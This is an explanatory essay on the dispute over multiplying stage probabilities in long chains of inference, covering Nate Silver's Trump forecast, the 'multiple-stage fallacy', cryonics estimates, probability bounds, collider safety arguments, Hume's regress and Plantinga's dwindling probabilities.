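# Error accumulation in long chains of inference and the dispute over multiplying stage probabilities

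## Long chains of inference and the charge against multiplying stages

A chain of inference is an argument whose conclusion depends on several steps, each of which may be wrong. Criminal cases, engineering forecasts and political predictions often rely on such chains. A common way to estimate the probability of the conclusion is to list the events or claims that must all hold, give each a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Each item on the list is a stage, and the product is a stage-wise estimate.

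Critics of multiplying stage probabilities say that the method gives results that are too low. The best known critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who in 2016 named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Whether it is a fallacy is still disputed. The argument started with an American primary election and a blog post about cryonics, and it is sharpest over estimates of catastrophe from artificial intelligence, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate based on six premises.

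### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. By definition it equals the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of A. Move the denominator to the other side, as a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare does, and the result is a rule for multiplying: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). A third event adds a third factor:

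P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of events.

Take a commuter who reaches her island office by bus, then train, then ferry. Suppose that over 1,000 winter mornings each of the three runs on time on 800. Multiplying 0.8 by itself three times gives 0.512, so she might expect 512 mornings without a delay. But ice slows the bus, the train and the ferry alike. On the 800 mornings when the bus is on time there is usually no ice, and the train is on time on 720 of those, which is 90%. On those 720 the ferry is on time on 684, or 95%. The right product is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684. Ice is a shared cause: it makes the stages succeed together or fail together, and a calculation that ignores it comes out too low. (With stages that get in each other's way, the same mistake gives a number that is too high.)

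The textbook chapter *Multiplication rule* gives the remedy, which is to condition the probability of each stage on the information about all previous stages. Nobody in the dispute denies this rule, but they disagree about whether people can supply the conditional probabilities it requires.

The distinction between conjunctive and disjunctive claims matters as much. A claim is conjunctive if all the listed things must happen, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. "She arrives by bus, train and ferry, all on time" is conjunctive. "She gets to work on time" is disjunctive, because a neighbour with a car and a boat might take her when the usual route fails. If the neighbour gets her to work on time on 100 of the 316 bad mornings, she is on time on 784 of the 1,000 mornings, and 0.684 is only the probability that the bus, train and ferry are all on time. The neighbour is an omitted route,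 a way for the outcome to occur even though one of the listed stages fails.

### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Donald Trump was then leading the polls for the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on Arbital, a wiki to which Yudkowsky contributed, lists Silver's stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, which multiplies to at most 1/64, a little under 2%, for all six.

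By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. The remaining two, at 50% each, would give him a 25% chance, but by Arbital's account prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave him 75%. The markets were then near a peak. *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* (Athavaley, 2016) reports that his chance on the exchange PredictIt fell from 67% in the last week of March to 44% on 1 April. Political Wire (2016) quotes Silver on the betting exchange Betfair, where the price fell from about 70% to 56% over roughly the same days. All these figures are above 25%, so the discrepancy is real, but it was about fifty points on Arbital's figure and only about twenty on PredictIt's a few days later.

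The market prices had problems of their own. Betfair's bettors gave Trump a 56% chance of the nomination and put the chance of a convention with more than one ballot at 63%, and Silver complained that the two prices made little sense together. For both to be right, Trump could have at most a 37% chance of winning on the first ballot. At least 19 points would then have to come from contested conventions, and he would need to win at least 30% of those.

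Silver did revise his number. In early January he put Trump's chances at 12 or 13%, according to Morris (2016) in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. Nobody had voted yet, so Trump had passed at most two of the six stages, and a 50% chance at each of the remaining four would have given about 6%. But a December update to the six-stages article said that the hardest hurdles were still to come, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. That is hard to reconcile with Silver having learned much from Trump's survival up to then.

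After Trump had effectively won, Silver published a post-mortem. The early forecasts were not based on a statistical model; they were "subjective odds", a phrase Morris picks out, written as percentages. Silver called them overconfident, but he also pointed out, as Business Insider reported, that a single event is a poor test of a probability. MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 2% or 5% was too low and that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate.

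A small change at each stage is enough to get there. Six equal factors multiply to 10% if each is about 68%, and to 15% if each is about 73%. Two remaining stages at those rates multiply to between 46% and 53%, roughly where the markets stood on 1 April. An error of about twenty points per stage therefore makes a sixfold to tenfold difference after six stages.

The neuroscientist and poll analyst Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, doubted that Silver would have revised his estimate if Trump had lost. He suspected Silver of picking a number "high enough to reduce embarrassment" but low enough to look credible. Wang advised trusting the polls, which had favoured Trump for months. If he is right, the main problem with the August estimate was that it ignored good evidence, a mistake forecasters can make whether or not they multiply stage probabilities.

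### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky published his complaint while the primaries were still under way. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) quotes it point by point, and Arbital has a slightly later version.

The main charge against multiplying stage probabilities is that people fail to condition each one on the earlier stages having succeeded. To estimate Trump's chance of passing the "Delegate accumulation" stage, for example, a forecaster has to assume that he has already beaten the field in the early states. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead pictured the Trump of August 2015, whom Silver expected to fade, trying to collect delegates in the spring.

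Knowing the chain rule does not prevent this error, because people update too little on a success they only imagine. A sceptic who watched Trump win New Hampshire would have to ask what he had got wrong about Republican voters. If he only supposes the win for a calculation, he tends to keep his old view of those voters and to estimate the next probability from it. Yudkowsky offers this as a guess about psychology, perhaps a sort of hindsight bias in reverse, and cites no experiment.

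He also charges that people forget routes to the outcome that the listed stages omit. The post that Kaufman quotes says that omitted routes did not seem critical in Silver's case, but Arbital says they played a part, because Trump won enough delegates in stage five to avoid a convention fight in stage six. One could just as well treat this as a conditioning error. If stage six means "wins a contested convention", a clear majority of delegates is a route around it. But if it means "the convention nominates him", its probability given a clear majority is close to one, and 50% was the wrong factor.

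People may also tend to avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%. Suppose an outcome needs ten stages, each of which really has a 97% chance given the ones before. It will happen about 74% of the time, but someone who thinks 97% is too confident and assigns 85% to each stage will get about 20%. Only experiments can show how strong this tendency is, but if it exists, the result depends partly on how many stages the problem is divided into. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to divide it into many.

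Arbital warns that readers who have studied overconfidence are especially prone to this error. The late-March price of 75% corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. A reader who has learned that people's 90% claims fail more than 10% of the time will want to lower both numbers. Yudkowsky concluded that the whole style of reasoning was "a doomed methodology" that nobody should use.

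That verdict goes well beyond what the Trump case can support. Arbital concedes that Silver might not have been wrong to give Trump a low probability in advance, since the nomination surprised a great many people. It faults his figure for the last two stages given the first four. But changing that figure from 25% to 75% raises the August estimate only from 1.6% to 4.7%, which is still a long shot. Even 2% could have been right, if the chance of passing the first four stages was nearer 3% than the 6% that comes from giving each stage a 50% chance. The founding example is decent evidence that Silver's factors were wrong, but much weaker evidence that their product was wrong, as the name "multiple-stage fallacy" implies.

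### Kaufman's reply

A second example, which Yudkowsky called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman listed about thirty things that could go wrong, from mistakes in the paperwork to a future in which nobody wants to run him as a computer simulation. He had decided in advance to sign up if the odds were 1 in 33 or better, because certain revival would be worth about $10,000 a year to him and membership cost about $300.

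Kaufman replied on 17 March 2016. On conditioning, he pointed to a footnote in the original post, which said that each probability assumed nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. For example, his probability that his cryonics company would fail assumed that society had not collapsed. The post does contain this footnote, so Yudkowsky's accusation was mistaken on this point.

Kaufman largely agreed that updating on imagined success is difficult. He called this a real downside and a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He said he had tried to allow for it by giving a low probability to simulation being too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers.

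He did not think he had omitted any serious route. The obvious candidate was physical revival, which he put below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect tissue from ice are so toxic. He agreed that one has to guard against middling probabilities, and admitted that the catch-all "other" entries in his first version had alone added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he had since fixed. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had wanted cryonics to work.

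*More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), a follow-up that Yudkowsky does not address in his complaint, already contained some evidence on the middling-probability charge. Kaufman had put 24 such questions to a group of friends on a bus and answered them himself. Multiplying each person's answers gave six chances of success, ranging from about 1 in 2 to Kaufman's own 1 in 1,500. The most hopeful person, Kelly, ended with a 35% chance of failure, which takes an average of about 98% per question. So a list of 24 items does not push everyone's estimate toward zero. Kaufman's own figure depends heavily on one answer. After reading a neuroscientist's comment, he gave a 95% chance that current freezing methods destroy something essential, while Kelly gave 0%. Without that factor his estimate would be about 1 in 75. The sample is tiny and people shared their answers aloud as they went, but the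 spread seems to reflect disagreement about brain tissue more than the length of the list.

Kaufman's broader point was that two examples cannot show whether a method helps or hurts in general. Only one of the two could be checked, since nobody yet knows how cryonics will turn out. As a counter-example, he offered the conversion funnel, in which people who run websites estimate the share of visitors who will complete each step toward a purchase and multiply those estimates. Kaufman says this does much better than guessing the total, but he gives no figures. The comparison also supports his case less than it seems to, because a website can count the visitors who reach each step, so every factor is a measured conditional frequency. Kaufman conceded that the method is weak when people have to imagine an unfamiliar world, which the funnel doesn't require.

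The same exchange was still going on a decade later, now about AI. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five stages to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and said he was explicitly conditioning each stage on the earlier ones. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, allowed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but replied that saying you condition does not mean you have done it well enough. To show how easily moderate-sounding factors mislead, Harms used a long product to make the danger look large. He gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, on the ground that 99% feels reasonable for any given year, and got a 63% chance of extinction.

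The dispute involves two questions. The first is how far confidence in a conclusion should fall as the chain of inference behind it gets longer. This is a matter of probability theory and philosophy, and it would arise even for a reasoner who never misjudged a stage. The second is whether people who multiply stage probabilities lower their confidence too far, which depends on how well they judge the stages and how their estimates compare with actual outcomes.

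## What probability theory requires of a many-step argument

### How doubts add up

If 1,000 arguments have twenty steps each, and each step goes wrong in ten of the arguments, then every step is 99% reliable. The number of arguments with no errors can range from 800, if no two errors fall in the same argument, to 990, if all the errors fall in the same ten. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, about 818 arguments have no errors, because 0.99 to the twentieth power is about 0.818.

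The same reasoning works for any list. Let the doubt about a step be one minus its probability. The chance that at least one step fails cannot exceed the sum of the doubts, and all the steps together cannot hold more often than the weakest of them does. So:

1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ P(all steps hold) ≤ probability of the least probable step

When the doubts add up to more than 1, the lower bound is simply zero.

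In *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995), the philosopher Dorothy Edgington illustrates this for two steps with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise, the matches total 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit in the box. They can't overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match. If the lengths are the probabilities of two claims, the overlap is the probability that both are true.

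How informative the bounds are depends on the size of the doubts:

| Steps | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 100 steps at 99% | 0% | 37% | 99% |
| 6 steps at 90% | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| 6 steps at 50% | 0% | 1.6% | 50% |

The range of possible probabilities for an argument widens as its list of steps gets longer. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study the same effect in several standard forms of inference, where adding premises makes the conclusion's probability less precise.

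In all four rows the independent figure is nearer the bottom of the range than the top. Someone who multiplies six unconditional probabilities of 50% may be up to 48 points too low, but can't be more than 1.6 points too high. The mathematics alone therefore gives critics of stage-wise estimates some support, because wrongly assuming independence on a long list can lower the answer much more than it can raise it. This asymmetry also explains why the dispute is about lists like Silver's, with factors around 50%, and much less about short lists of near-certainties.

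### Adams's result on valid arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. The conclusion is therefore at least as probable as the premises taken together. The lower bound on their joint probability also applies to the conclusion, so its uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Edgington credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with first recognising the importance of this result, in work he published from 1966 on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) attributes the theorem itself to Patrick Suppes, also in 1966.

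In Edgington's example, a student named John reads a notice that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. He then meets Bright, who says he isn't lecturing today, and concludes that Dullard will give the lecture. If John is 99% sure of the notice and 99% sure of what Bright said, he must be at least 98% sure of his conclusion.

The theorem accounts for doubt about the premises, but it applies only if the conclusion follows from them. If Mary has a 90% chance of getting a higher mark than John in a test, and John has an 80% chance of getting a higher mark than Sue, then Mary has at least a 70% chance of getting a higher mark than Sue. But if the premises are about who beats whom at tennis, we can infer nothing about Mary and Sue from the same two probabilities, because Sue can beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue. Someone who overlooks this difference will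 think the tennis argument has only two uncertain steps, and will miss the third and weakest, which is the inference from the premises to the conclusion.

Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, found that if a conclusion depends on every premise, its uncertainty can equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties, up to a maximum of 1. With a doubt of 1% per premise, a hundred premises are enough to leave the conclusion with no guaranteed minimum probability above zero. The uncertainty does reach 1 in a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. Each ticket is almost certain to lose, but the conclusion that no ticket will win is false.

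Redundancy avoids this problem, and Adams and Levine thought it was characteristic of real reasoning from many premises. Suppose a telephone survey reaches 1,000 people who all say they are Democrats, and each report has a 2% chance of being wrong. The conclusion that all 1,000 are Democrats requires every report to be right. The chances of error add up to 20, far above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, and if the errors are independent, the conclusion has about two chances in a billion of being true. But the conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats is at least 80% likely, however the errors are related, because on average 20 reports are wrong, and if 100 or more were wrong over a fifth of the time, the average would exceed 20.

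Both conclusions rest on the same thousand premises, so the number of premises alone cannot determine how much confidence to lose. That depends on how many of them can fail before the conclusion loses its support.

Independence would make the weaker conclusion practically certain instead of 80% likely. But Adams and Levine point out that independence is an empirical assumption. If the interviewer had called a wrong list of numbers, for example, many reports could be wrong at once.

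### What a shared cause does

Suppose a bill has to pass six votes, and its supporters don't know whether the party leadership privately backs it. The bill has a 95% chance of passing each vote if the leadership backs it and a 30% chance if not. The supporters think the two cases are equally likely, so they should give the bill a 62.5% chance of passing any vote taken alone.

Multiplying the 62.5% chances for all six votes gives 6%. The correct method is to calculate the bill's chance separately with and without the leadership's backing, then average the two. The bill passes all six votes 73.5% of the time with that backing and 0.07% of the time without it, so its overall chance is 37%, about six times the figure from simple multiplication.

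The chain rule also gives 37% if each factor takes account of the votes before it. Every vote the bill survives is evidence that the leadership backs it, so the factors rise:

| Vote | Chance of passing, given that it passed all earlier votes |
|---|---|
| First | 62.5% |
| Second | 79.4% |
| Third | 89.1% |
| Fourth | 93.0% |
| Fifth | 94.4% |
| Sixth | 94.8% |

After four passes, the supporters can be 99% sure that the leadership is on their side. The chance of passing the last two votes is then 89%, while a supporter who still used the original 62.5% for each would calculate 39%. The first four votes are only evidence of which of the two situations the bill was in from the start, and they need not affect the fifth.

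Yudkowsky suspected that people who know they should condition still don't condition enough. Suppose a supporter in this example moves each factor only half as far from 62.5% as she should, giving 71% for the second vote, 76% for the third, and so on. She has conditioned every stage on the earlier ones, but her product is 16%, less than half the correct probability.

A shared cause can also make the multiplied figure too high. Suppose a bill's sponsors are equally likely to add a compromise clause or leave it out. With the clause, the bill has a 90% chance in the lower house and 10% in the upper house, and without it the figures are reversed. Each house, taken alone, has a 50% chance of passing the bill, which multiplies to 25%, but the true chance that both pass it is 9%. The direction of the error depends on the particular subject.

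### Failed events and failed premises

People multiply probabilities in the same way for chains of events and chains of premises. In a chain of events, such as the six votes, the failure of any item may stop the outcome. In a chain of premises, each item is part of a reason for believing the conclusion. If one premise is false, the argument no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Its probability returns to roughly its prior probability, which is what it was before anyone made the argument.

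One formula handles both. Let X be the outcome or conclusion, and let A be the claim that everything on the list holds. Either A is true or it isn't, so:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives P(A). If the list is complete, meaning that X is certain once every item holds, then P(X|A) is 1 and the formula becomes P(A) plus a term that can't be negative, so the product is only a lower bound on the probability of X.

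For a chain of events, the second term covers the omitted routes. Suppose that if the bill fails any of its six votes, its sponsors have a 20% chance of getting the same text into the budget. The chance that it becomes law is then 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.2, or about 50%. A single omitted route can change the estimate most when the product is small, as it can be when a chain has many stages. If all the listed stages hold with probability 1%, a 5% chance of reaching the outcome another way when a stage fails raises the total to about 6%. If they all hold with probability 90%, the same 5% adds only half a percentage point.

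The product is a lower bound only if the list is complete in the sense above. If the president can veto the bill after the sixth vote, P(X|A) is less than 1 and the product may be too high. Critics of stage-wise estimates usually look for routes that the list omits, but defenders can fairly look for missing obstacles.

The product of the premises' probabilities can be much lower than the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a historian thinks, from the handwriting, that a letter is 60% likely to date from the 1790s. She then works out an argument for that date from the paper, with five premises that are each 90% likely given the ones before. The probability that all five are true is 59%. If she took that as the probability of the date, a fairly good argument for the date would have made her less confident in it. If the date is still 60% likely when at least one premise is false, the formula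 gives 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84%.

Going back to exactly 60% when the argument fails is a simplification. If one of the premises is that the paper mill was open by 1799, but it opened in 1805, then the letter can't be from the 1790s. That premise is a requirement for the conclusion as well as a reason to believe it. Real lists often mix requirements with premises that only support the conclusion, so each item needs its own check of whether its being false would rule out the conclusion or only remove one reason to accept it.

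The prior also determines how much an argument's length lowers the probability of its conclusion. If the historian had started at one in ten thousand, because the argument named one particular clerk as the writer, the second term would be close to zero and her answer would be almost exactly the product. Multiplying the premises' probabilities is therefore nearly right when the conclusion would be very improbable without the argument, but badly wrong when it was plausible anyway.

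### When the argument itself may be flawed

The best-known use of this formula concerns very small risks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that this figure is P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants P(X) also has to consider the probability that the argument is unsound, and the probability of catastrophe in that case.

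Suppose the argument looks very solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that even with a flaw the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million. The total is just over that, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also note that hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1 to 2% of administrations, despite having strong reasons to get simple arithmetic right. Scientists assessing a risk have more time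 to check their work, but Ord and colleagues doubt that these scientists are many orders of magnitude more reliable, and think one error per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess.

They divide the possible flaws into three groups. The background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth from its heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was adding more. The model built on the theory may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected reactions involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The calculations may also be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The probability that the argument is sound is then P(theory) × P(model|theory) × P(calculations). This is itself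 a stage-wise estimate, with the model conditioned on the theory.

### Thirty steps to a safe collider

Their main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. A 1999 analysis by Dar, De Rújula and a colleague became a key part of the safety case. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time. If those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, forming stars would absorb some of them and be destroyed, so the observed rate of supernovae limits how often this can happen. The analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

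Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in that argument. If each has a one in ten thousand chance of a calculation or modelling error, the chances add up to 0.3%. This is more than a million times the risk estimate, but it is the chance that the argument is flawed, not the chance of disaster. The possibility of error contributes as much risk as the published estimate if the chance of disaster given a flaw is about one in 1.5 million, and more if that chance is higher.

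In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even if such disasters were common, everyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had escaped so far. Ord and colleagues rightly present this as proof that experts can miss a serious gap in an important safety argument. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the gap, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the risk added by a possible flaw depends on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails.

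That is also the hardest number to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, Ord and colleagues work backwards from an assumed acceptable limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of destroying the Earth must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They say it would be overly bold to assume this without a further argument.

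A physicist could reply that 0.15% is enormous for a machine nobody would otherwise expect to destroy the planet. Ord and colleagues accept a similar reply about dropping a pencil, where no plausible mechanism exists and not dropping it seems just as dangerous. The colliders are a harder case because physicists had proposed mechanisms. The size of the correction depends on how seriously one takes those mechanisms before hearing the safety argument, which the formula doesn't determine. The formula gives firmer grounds for distrusting extremely small probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument that people have made is reliable enough to support an overall probability that small unless the event was almost as improbable before the argument.

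With Steven Giddings, Mangano had also written an analysis of black holes at the LHC that reduces the problem, because a disaster would require all three of its arguments to fail. The first is that any black holes would decay at once. The second is that if they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have caused visible damage. The third is that if they were somehow both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

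If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail one time in a million. But the upper bound on a conjunction also applies to failures, so if all three relied on the same mistaken piece of physics, the chance of them all failing could be as high as 1%. Extra arguments help to the extent that it would take different mistakes to defeat them.

Ord and colleagues say that doubt about an argument raises the estimated probability of catastrophe in their examples only because the reported figures are so low that almost any alternative is higher. The same doubt would lower the estimate if the reported probability were close to 100%. It makes little difference to a probability in the middle if the chance of a flaw is small, as in their example of a shift from 10% to 10.001%.

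The same correction applies to a stage-wise estimate if A is the claim that the list of stages describes the problem correctly. Suppose a forecaster's stages multiply to 2%, but there is a one in five chance that the list is badly wrong, in which case she would estimate 10%. Her overall estimate should be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. If she would estimate 1% without the list, her overall estimate should fall to 1.8%. Doubting the list moves her estimate toward the one she would give without it, which may be higher or lower.

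### What the axioms leave open

Bad forecasts cannot refute the chain rule. One forum commenter jokingly called the belief that the rule is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", but agreed with Yudkowsky that there is a real problem with how people use it. If multiplying stage probabilities gives estimates that are too low, the error must be in the probabilities people assign or the stages they list.

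The axioms do provide one check on those numbers. Splitting a stage into two cannot change the right answer, because the two new factors must multiply to the old one. A 64% stage, for example, might become two 80% stages. In the example of the bill, the six correct factors average about 85%, and twelve factors for the same process would have to average about 92%. A forecaster whose total falls when she lists the same events in finer steps has made a mistake in at least one of her two estimates, but she can't determine which from probability theory alone.

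## Philosophical disputes over confidence that shrinks with length

### Hume's regress

An argument can also grow longer because each judgement in it seems to need a further judgement about the reliability of the person judging. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that anyone who keeps adding these further judgements will end with "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

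Hume starts from arithmetic, where the rules are certain but people make slips when they apply them. A merchant who adds up a long account is therefore only probably right about the total. The probability depends on the merchant's experience and the length of the account. Hume then notes that a long sum consists of simple additions of two numbers. If those were certain, the total would be certain too, so he concludes that even the simple additions are only probable.

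Suppose an accountant is 95% sure of a total because she got 95 of her last 100 totals right. She may have misremembered that record, so she has to allow for that too. Her judgement of her memory may also be wrong, and so on forever. Hume says that each new judgement must weaken the original belief, even if it supports the one before, because it is itself only probable. He adds that no finite quantity can survive an infinite number of reductions.

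Neither claim is right. Being unsure of a probability is a reason to lower it only if the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. If the accountant's true record is equally likely to be 93 or 97 out of 100, her chance of being right is the average of the two, which is still 95%. If she knows that she tends to dwell on her mistakes, 97 is more likely, and she should become more confident.

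The regress also leads to a contradiction. The accountant gives a 5% probability to the total being wrong, and the same series of doubts should reduce that to zero too. But the probabilities that the total is right and that it is wrong must add up to 100%, so they can't both fall to zero. At worst, doubts about her reliability should return her to what she would think without having done the sum, just as doubts about a safety report return a reader to his earlier estimate of the risk.

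Suppose there are infinitely many reductions, with the first doubt taking away 1 percentage point, the next half a point, the next a quarter, and so on. Together they never take away more than 2 points, so the accountant stays above 93%. The result depends on whether the doubts have a finite sum. If each doubt instead removed 1% of her remaining confidence, that confidence would halve after 69 rounds and eventually approach zero. It would also approach zero if the doubts removed 1% of what remained, then a half, a third and a quarter of 1%, and so on, but halving it would take roughly 10³⁰ rounds.

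Hume gives no reason to expect doubts that large. Someone who allows five points for her own mistakes is probably off by only a point or two. A tiny allowance, like the one-in-a-billion risk in the report that Ord and colleagues discuss, may need one large correction, but that doesn't mean it needs an endless series of them.

Hume did not think anyone could accept the conclusion. He used the regress to argue that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning, because after one or two rounds the mind is straining and further doubts stop affecting it. If the regress fails, we don't need this theory to explain why belief survives. More usefully, he says that a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof, and more confident still when his friends approve it. Checking a proof produces new evidence, and merely reflecting that one is fallible does not, so extra steps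 can make an argument more trustworthy if they are checks.

### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued more directly that length reduces confidence. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), he asked how far historical evidence, without help from faith, can support the central claims of Christianity, which he calls G. The dispute that followed was largely about how to combine probabilities, and the same questions apply to any long historical argument.

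He applies the chain rule to a series of claims that leads to G. K is everything we know apart from theism, and he assesses each claim on K together with the claims above it:

| Claim | Plantinga's probability |
|---|---|
| T: God exists | at least 0.9 |
| A: God would make some revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 |
| B: Jesus' teachings can sensibly be extended to G | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| C: Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 |
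| D: in raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 |
| E: the extension of his teachings to G is true | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The lower ends of these ranges multiply to 0.21, and Plantinga gives 0.35 for the midpoints. He calls it ludicrous to assign exact numbers to such claims, but thinks vague reasoning should still roughly follow the rules of probability. He concludes that if K were all we had to go on, agnosticism would be sensible. The main problem is what he calls the principle of dwindling probabilities. A person making such an argument has to multiply the probabilities of the intermediate claims, and can't simply add each claim to K once it looks likely.

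Plantinga is right that it is a mistake to treat each claim as settled before moving on to the next. Someone who did so would be too confident, ending up with only the last factor, about 0.8, instead of 0.35. Yudkowsky accused Silver of the opposite mistake. Plantinga also explicitly conditions every stage on the earlier ones.

Plantinga's conclusion that K "isn't anywhere nearly sufficient to support serious belief in G" is harder to defend, because 0.35 is, as he says himself, a minimum, and is compatible with a true figure of 0.8. A low minimum shows that this argument fails to establish G, but the evidence might still support G in other ways. Plantinga also says that somewhat higher probabilities wouldn't change the result much, but with every factor at the top of its range, and T at 1, the product is 0.58, nearly three times the lowest figure.

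### Whether later evidence raises earlier claims

Plantinga based his reconstruction on the work of Richard Swinburne, who had argued for Christianity on historical grounds. In *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, Swinburne (2004) replied that Plantinga's calculation leaves out other ways G could be true. For example, God might have endorsed the teaching of the church Jesus founded even if that teaching was not a sensible extension of what Jesus taught, though Swinburne thinks this is not very probable. Including such omitted cases could raise the probability of G, but not above that of God's existence, which G requires.

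He also objects that the principle would apply to any long argument in history or science, where people do reach very probable conclusions. Suppose 90 widgets chosen at random from a batch of 100 are all red. Swinburne thinks 0.9 is a reasonable probability that the whole batch is red, although this requires a further claim about each of the ten remaining widgets. His figure is right if every possible number of red widgets was equally likely at the start. The probability is then 91/101, or about 90%, and each of the ten factors is about 99%. The ten steps lower the probability very little because the same fact, that the factory probably makes red widgets, supports all of them. But a defender of Plantinga could accept this and still deny that the claims about Jesus support one another so closely.

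The more important objection is about evidence. Timothy McGrew criticised Plantinga's argument in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004). Plantinga answered with *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006), and Timothy and Lydia McGrew replied in the same issue of the journal with *On the historical argument* (2006). A post in the forum thread *Torley Presents Alter's Case Against the Resurrection* summarises the McGrews' main point as being that new evidence for religious belief also raises the probability that God exists. On this view, it misdescribes the historical argument to fix that probability first and then only multiply downward.

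In an example from archaeology, a historian uses old documents to estimate a 50% probability that a fort once stood on a hill. If it did, she thinks there is a 20% chance that an army burned it, so the probability of a burned fort is 10%. Diggers then find charred timber mixed with musket balls. The chance of such a find is 90% if there was a burned fort, 5% if there was a fort that never burned, and 1% if there was no fort. The find therefore raises the probability of a fort to 96% and that of a burned fort to 78%.

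A burned fort is now more probable than a fort of any kind was before the dig. Evidence for the later step has raised the probability of the earlier one, as the McGrews say it can. But on the same evidence, a burned fort is still less probable than a fort, as Plantinga's principle requires. The mistake would be to multiply probabilities from before and after the dig. After the dig, the chance that the fort burned, if there was one, is 82%. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of a fort before the dig would give 41%, about half the correct figure.

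Plantinga's definition of K gives him an answer to the McGrews. If K contains everything we know apart from theism, it includes the historical evidence, and the first factor should already reflect any support that evidence gives to T. Swinburne agrees that probabilities can only fall as claims are added to fixed evidence. But the book doesn't settle whether Plantinga's 0.9 takes the historical evidence into account. Plantinga chose the number "arbitrarily", as a generous improvement on Swinburne's conclusion that theism is more probable than not.

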